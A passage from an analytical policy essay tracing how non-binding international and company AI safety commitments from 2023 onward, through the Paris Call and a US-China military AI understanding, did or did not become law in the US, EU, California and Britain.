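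The same week, dozens of countries signed a separate French declaration on protecting children from AI (The National, *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children*, 2026). France could evidently still gather many governments, but far fewer were ready to sign a text about frontier models.

### The American and Chinese understanding

Eleven days after the Paris Call, Bessent announced an agreement between the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for frontier AI. He told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*,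 2026).

No written text from the talks recorded the understanding, so it falls outside the International Law Commission committee's definition of a non-binding agreement, though it fits Lipson's broader category of informal agreements. Two rivals can announce a shared principle quickly without negotiating over what it requires.

Without a text, it is hard to know what Trump and Xi agreed to. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an officer approved the system that selects the targets. Bessent's version covers all military decisions that use AI, while the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to launching major strikes. Udinmwen also pointed out that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

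In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its published account of their meeting. The 2026 understanding covers far more but is less well documented. It does address military AI, which the Bletchley Declaration did not mention and the Council of Europe convention excludes.

### Precision, legal force and numbers

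| Agreement | Who agreed | Most specific undertaking |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Cooperate on frontier risks and support a research network |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries | Develop shared risk thresholds |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish thresholds by February 2025 and withhold models that cannot be kept below them |
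| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | General goals on access, jobs and energy |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Voluntary projects to spread AI's benefits |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission | Explore an institution for standards and verification |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies at signing | Build shutdown mechanisms and protect whistleblowers |
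| US–China understanding, November 2026 | Two countries | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI |

Every agreement in the table is non-binding, and none commits its signatories to negotiate a treaty. The closest is the September 2026 request to "explore" an institution. This weakens the preparation explanation for international rules. A deadline of a few months can explain why governments did not write a treaty for Bletchley, but it cannot explain why their agreements were still non-binding three years later.

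The agreements became more precise in Seoul, less precise in Paris and New Delhi, and more precise again in late 2026. Promises by companies gained the most precision. In July 2023, the leading developers promised to test their models. By May 2024, they were promising to hold back any model that failed the tests, which is roughly the progress one would expect from a first stage. Governments made little comparable progress in what they required of themselves.

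More countries generally joined as the texts became vaguer, and fewer joined when the texts returned to dangerous models. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since governments rarely sign agreements they would find hard to keep. The Seoul ministers' statement is an exception. It set a fairly specific task, and nearly as many countries joined it as had joined the Bletchley declaration. But it is also the one on which governments failed to deliver, so it does little to weaken the pattern.

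### Whether new governments explain the turn

The shift at the Paris summit may have been due to changes of government. Labour replaced Rishi Sunak's government in July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, three weeks before the summit. If these changes explain the shift, it is not evidence of how strongly governments agreed in 2023.

This is largely right for the United States. The Biden administration signed in Seoul, and there is no reason to think it would have objected to the Paris statement on Vance's grounds. It is much less certain that it would have accepted binding limits, given its position in the Council of Europe talks and Buchanan's praise for "non-regulatory" rules in December 2024.

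The change of governing party does not easily explain Britain's position. In opposition, Labour had promised compulsory tests for frontier models, so its election should have made Britain keener on firm agreements. Instead, the new government refused to sign a voluntary one, though perhaps because the text was too weak.

Under Macron, who was president throughout, France joined the Bletchley Declaration, chose a programme for its own summit that focused much less on catastrophic risk, and then returned to that subject in November 2026. It chose the broader programme before the American election. The emphasis had already begun to change in Seoul, where countries stressed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety while Biden and Sunak were still in office.

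The Trump administration's conduct also varied. It refused to sign in Paris in 2025, signed in New Delhi a year later, and reached an understanding with China nine months after that. The content of each agreement can explain some of these differences, but elections cannot explain any of them. The New Delhi declaration placed almost no demands on American companies, and the understanding with China was an unwritten principle about military decisions. The Paris Call, which the administration did not join, dealt with how companies develop their models.

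A change of government can also be a reason to want a binding agreement. A treaty might not have held the Trump administration to its commitments, since states can withdraw, but withdrawal takes a formal notice and a public explanation. The new administration could abandon what Biden's officials had agreed in Seoul just by stopping work on it.

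## How much of the 2023 texts became law

A government can ignore a summit statement but has to repeal a law, so if the 2023 texts were a first stage towards binding rules, their contents should have moved into legislation. Overlap between the texts and later laws is weak evidence of this, since anyone regulating frontier AI would probably have thought of testing and security. Stronger evidence is a law that repeats a pledge's wording, or drafters who name the pledge as a source. On that evidence, later laws took a good deal of wording from the 2023 texts, but few of the duties in those laws came from them.

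### The American order of October 2023

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023, a little over three months after the companies made their pledges. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests.

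The testing clause in Biden's executive order comes from the July pledges. Until the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology had written guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The July list covers the same subjects in the same order and then adds bias. Jones (2023), in *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order*, also linked the two documents, noting that companies had volunteered to share information in July and now had a legal duty to do so. The head of an AI security company told Jones that the government could sue any company that refused.

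The order, however, made only part of the July pledge binding. The companies had promised to test their models, but the order only required them to report their results. Until NIST's guidance arrived, a company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had nothing to report on the subject. Companies also had to describe any measures they took to secure their model weights, but the order did not require them to take any.

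Unlike the three 2023 texts, the order set a measurable threshold. It applied for the time being to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at that speed without interruption, such a cluster would reach the model threshold in

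10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the order resembled the July pledges in applying only to models more advanced than those already on sale.

Several pledges did not become legal duties. The reports went to the government, so the companies' promise to inform the public remained voluntary. So did their promises to reward outsiders for finding flaws, to watermark AI-generated content and to research social risks. This is probably largely because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which concerns national defence and could hardly support a duty to study bias. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that even the reporting duty went too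 far, since earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises. No court is known to have ruled on this before the order ended.

On the first anniversary of the order, Nicol Turner Lee warned in a collection of comments from Brookings (2024) that the order needed strong backing from Congress to protect it from partisanship. Donald Trump had already said he would revoke it, and he did so on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it by then. The order had lasted 448 days. Its reporting duty, the only general federal duty that came from the July pledges, had been in force for less time.

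A voluntary arrangement from the same period lasted longer. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but kept the agreements. According to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026), it announced in May 2026 that it had renegotiated them and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

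Legal force did not make the reporting duty more durable than the testing agreements. Trump had campaigned against Biden's order and could cancel it with a signature. Few voters had heard of the testing agreements, and both the companies and the new administration found them useful. But the agreements also depended on the administration. Tillipman writes that in June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause publishing its assessments. Only an act of Congress would have made either arrangement hard for the next president to change.

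### What the EU took from the G7 code

The EU began drafting duties for general-purpose models before the Hiroshima process existed, so the first drafts cannot have come from it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act contained no such duties, but on 11 May 2023, eight days before the Hiroshima summit opened, two committees of the European Parliament voted to add some. These would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks and test their models.

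CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* reports that members of the European Parliament who had worked on the EU's AI Act said the G7 code "directly inspired" some sections. The timing makes this possible. Negotiators worked out the Act's stricter tier, for models that pose "systemic risk", in the autumn of 2023, while the G7 was finishing its code. They reached a political agreement in December, about six weeks after the code came out. But CSIS did not name the members, and its report was supported by the Japanese government, which had led the Hiroshima process, so the claim needs checking against the text of the Act.

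CSIS's example was the article on codes of practice, which was Article 52 in the version it used and is Article 56 in the final Act. The article directs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage such codes "taking into account international approaches". The final text kept this phrase, but it is weak evidence of influence because it does not name the G7 code, and the AI Office can consider an approach and then reject it.

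The Act's preamble contains much better evidence. Recital 110 lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", and several of its phrases come from the 2023 texts:

- The Bletchley Declaration supplied "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".
- The G7 code supplied the danger of a chain reaction that harms an entire city.
- The passage on cyberattacks mentions "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use", a phrase that the G7 had itself taken from the White House commitments.

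Wording that seven American companies accepted in July 2023 was thus part of a European law within a year. But it is in a recital, which only helps courts and officials interpret the law. The duties are in Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the models secure. The G7 code covers the same subjects, but Parliament's committees had already proposed testing and risk reduction in May 2023. The 2023 texts helped lawmakers describe the dangers but probably had less influence on the decision to impose duties.

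The members of Parliament also hoped the G7 code would gain a legal function. They wanted companies that followed it to have a "presumption of conformity" with the EU's own code of practice, meaning that regulators would assume a company complied unless they had reason to think otherwise. CSIS considered the G7's eleven actions too vague for this, and calculated in March 2024 that the G7 had about eleven months to add detail before the EU needed a draft of its own code. The G7 did not rewrite the actions. In February 2025, the month by which CSIS had wanted a much more detailed code, the OECD opened its questionnaire about the existing one.

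Under the final Act, companies get a presumption of conformity by meeting European harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the Commission requests from official standards bodies. Until those exist, companies may rely on the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The G7 code has neither status, so companies that follow it never gained the presumption.

The Commission published the EU's code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter calls for companies to write a framework with tiers of risk, and to decide whether the risk is acceptable before a model goes on sale. In these respects, the chapter is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the G7 code. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did, but they must then show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's duties. Developers that ignore the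 G7 code face no similar requirement.

In the EU, the Hiroshima code filled a gap until a law arrived, as Vestager had proposed in Luleå. But that law was already in progress, and few other governments have followed the EU. Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

### From company frameworks to California's SB 53

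California's legislature first tried to regulate frontier AI in 2024, when it passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire independent auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts to study the subject.

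On 29 September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and secures unreleased model weights. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days.

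In the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but found that not all of them reported enough. It therefore made the practice compulsory. The preparation explanation predicts this sequence, in which companies try out a measure and lawmakers then apply it to the ones that lag behind.

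But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their frameworks on their own initiative, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice to other companies. Of the 2023 texts, the July pledges had not asked companies for a framework, and the G7 code asked only for policies on managing risk. In its analysis *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) names SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the experts' report as the bill's inspirations and does not mention the White House pledges. SB 53 does put the computing threshold from Biden's revoked order into state law, probably by way of SB 1047, which had used the same threshold before Newsom vetoed it.

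The table sets the eight July pledges beside the legal duties on developers that cover similar ground, whatever their origin.

| July 2023 pledge | Biden's order, 2023–2025 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Report test results to the government | Evaluate models with systemic risk | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risk, with summaries of results |
| Information sharing | Report to the government | Report serious incidents to the AI Office | Report critical incidents to the state |
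| Model weights | Report how the company protects them | Keep models with systemic risk secure | Publish security practices |
| Outside reports of flaws | None | None | Give the public a way to contact the developer |
| AI-generated content | None | Mark it so that machines can detect it | None |
| Public reporting | None | Publish a summary of training data | Publish a report with each new model |
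| Research on social risks | None | None | None |
| Social benefit | None | None | None |

The California law also shows how a legislature can turn a company's own promise into a legal duty without setting any safety standard. Suppose a developer's framework rules out releasing a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Releasing one anyway would break a promise under the Seoul commitments, and SB 53 makes it illegal. The law also bans materially false statements about whether a company follows its framework, so California's attorney general does not need the strained deception argument that lawyers had to make for the July pledges.

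The company can, however, rewrite its framework without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The maximum fine is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, so publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

Amendments in the legislature weakened the bill, leaving it close to what the leading developers had already promised to do. According to the committee's analysis, the amendments removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million, and made companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry groups opposed it or asked for changes.

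Voluntary frameworks may have prepared the way for California's law or limited how far it could go, and the veto of SB 1047 favours the second view. Newsom objected that SB 1047 focused only on the largest and most expensive models, yet he signed SB 53, which does the same. The bills differed much more in how heavily they burdened companies. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's ban on dangerous releases and its compulsory audits, which went beyond existing practice. Newsom had also asked for rules better grounded in evidence, and the experts' report gave him some justification for signing. California still legislated, although critics of the July pledges had feared that voluntary frameworks might prevent it.

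The Trump administration has threatened laws of this kind. In December 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including ones that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). Nonnecke had raised the same constitutional problem in 2023 as a reason to prefer pledges. The law firm Jenner & Block expected California to be a likely target of the list, which was due by March 2026 (*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress or a court would have to displace SB 53, and neither is known to have done so. California's first public summary of safety incidents is due from January 2027.

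### Britain's promised bill

Britain made the most direct promise to turn the pledges into law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July the new government said it would seek to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that a bill the following year would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. Sunak had obtained those agreements before and at Bletchley.

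The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the end of 2025. The AI Security Institute still had no regulatory power in April 2026, and Parliament does not appear to have passed a frontier AI law since. Testing in Britain remains voluntary.

Labour had a very large majority in the House of Commons, so it had the power to legislate, and two years is long enough to write a short bill about testing. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. If so, Labour did not legislate because it was unwilling to accept the drawbacks of binding rules. This version of the shallow-consensus explanation also fits Sunak's government, which had openly opposed early legislation. But Labour did not negotiate the Bletchley Declaration, so its failure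 to act is only indirect evidence of why the declaration was non-binding.

### An American voluntary scheme with export controls behind it

US policy on frontier AI changed abruptly after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that set up a voluntary review of new models. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as power grid operators, get access. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

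The review resembles the testing that companies promised in July 2023, but it mostly has a separate origin. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces it to the alarm over Mythos. The order deals with cybersecurity, whereas the 2023 pledges also covered biological weapons, bias and self-replication. The government already had voluntary access to models through CAISI. The order moved the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, who uses a classified benchmark to determine which models count as "covered".

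The evidence that the industry influenced this text is unusually direct. Tillipman recounts that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. No comparable account has emerged of how companies influenced the G7 code or the Bletchley Declaration.

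Ten days after the signing, the administration used a binding law to restrict two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had warned officials that users could get around the models' safeguards. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would receive a letter imposing export controls. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei called back that night after realising that Anthropic would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

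Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, and the Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. But a company that offers a model publicly online cannot easily tell which users are foreign, so everyone lost access to the models. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. CAISI and the NSA rejected its first fixes, and the models returned on 1 July after agency heads approved the changes. Meanwhile, cybersecurity experts had told the administration that other leading models had the same weakness.

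On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The company did not think this kind of access process should become the "long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk analysis firm RANE. OpenAI released the model fully on 9 July, a day after Axios reported that the administration had given it "the green light". OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, and the government had not yet finished the voluntary framework.

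The regulatory-threat model explains how a request can work like an order, although the firm now fears having an AI model taken off the market rather than a costly law. If removal would cost the firm 100, and refusing the request would raise the chance of removal from 5 to 40 per cent, the firm would accept a delay that costs it up to 35. Carrying out the threat would have taken a majority in both houses of Congress in July 2023, but in June 2026 it took a letter from the commerce secretary, and every developer had just seen one sent.

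Government contracts also put pressure on developers to take part in the voluntary review. Earlier in 2026, after a contract dispute, the administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered the whole government to stop using its technology, until a court temporarily blocked both measures. Tillipman argues that agencies can make the voluntary review a requirement without issuing a rule. An agency might at first score bidders higher for having taken part, and later refuse to consider those that had not. A contractor that builds its products on another company's model would then demand that the model's developer take part, even if the developer had never signed a government contract.

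The US government's FedRAMP programme for checking the security of cloud services began as guidance to agencies, became in practice a condition for selling to them, and was later written into statute. It supports the explanation that non-binding texts are preparation for law better than anything in the history of the 2023 texts does. But with FedRAMP the government was the customer, and could refuse to buy from companies that did not comply.

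Whether the 2026 scheme already amounts to licensing is disputed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary system of approval, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank with very different politics, largely agreed. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took the opposite view, reading the text as a sign that the administration had little appetite for regulation. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official said the government does not provide approvals for companies' releases, but two people said officials were deciding which companies got early access.

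CSIS was right that the text binds no developer. The compulsion came from export controls and contracts. It is hard to measure how much the June controls changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI had promised early access within days of the order's signing, before the controls, and its chief executive had praised the order for getting "the balance right". Companies also had reason to welcome a voluntary scheme because, as Tillipman notes, agreeing to one is the best argument against a compulsory one. But two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI gave up its plan to open GPT-5.6 to everybody at once, and that delay is better evidence of pressure than its earlier promise.

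Outsiders also cannot tell what companies have agreed to. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration reviewed a draft of the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 August. It finalised the framework that month without publishing it. In October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The July 2023 pledges had been public, so researchers could at least score the companies against them. A company that thinks the NSA has wrongly classified its model has no right under the order to see the benchmark or appeal.

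The events of June 2026 also weaken the claim that the White House lacked legal power in 2023. Just Security, a legal publication, argued that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to lawfully create a compulsory licensing system. Export controls rest on an existing statute, which was also available to President Biden. But he faced no model with Mythos's hacking abilities, and an emergency power to restrict one model is a poor substitute for a general duty to test all models. Congress could create such a duty. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still listing proposals to require testing before release and presenting the choice between voluntary and compulsory tests as one for Congress.
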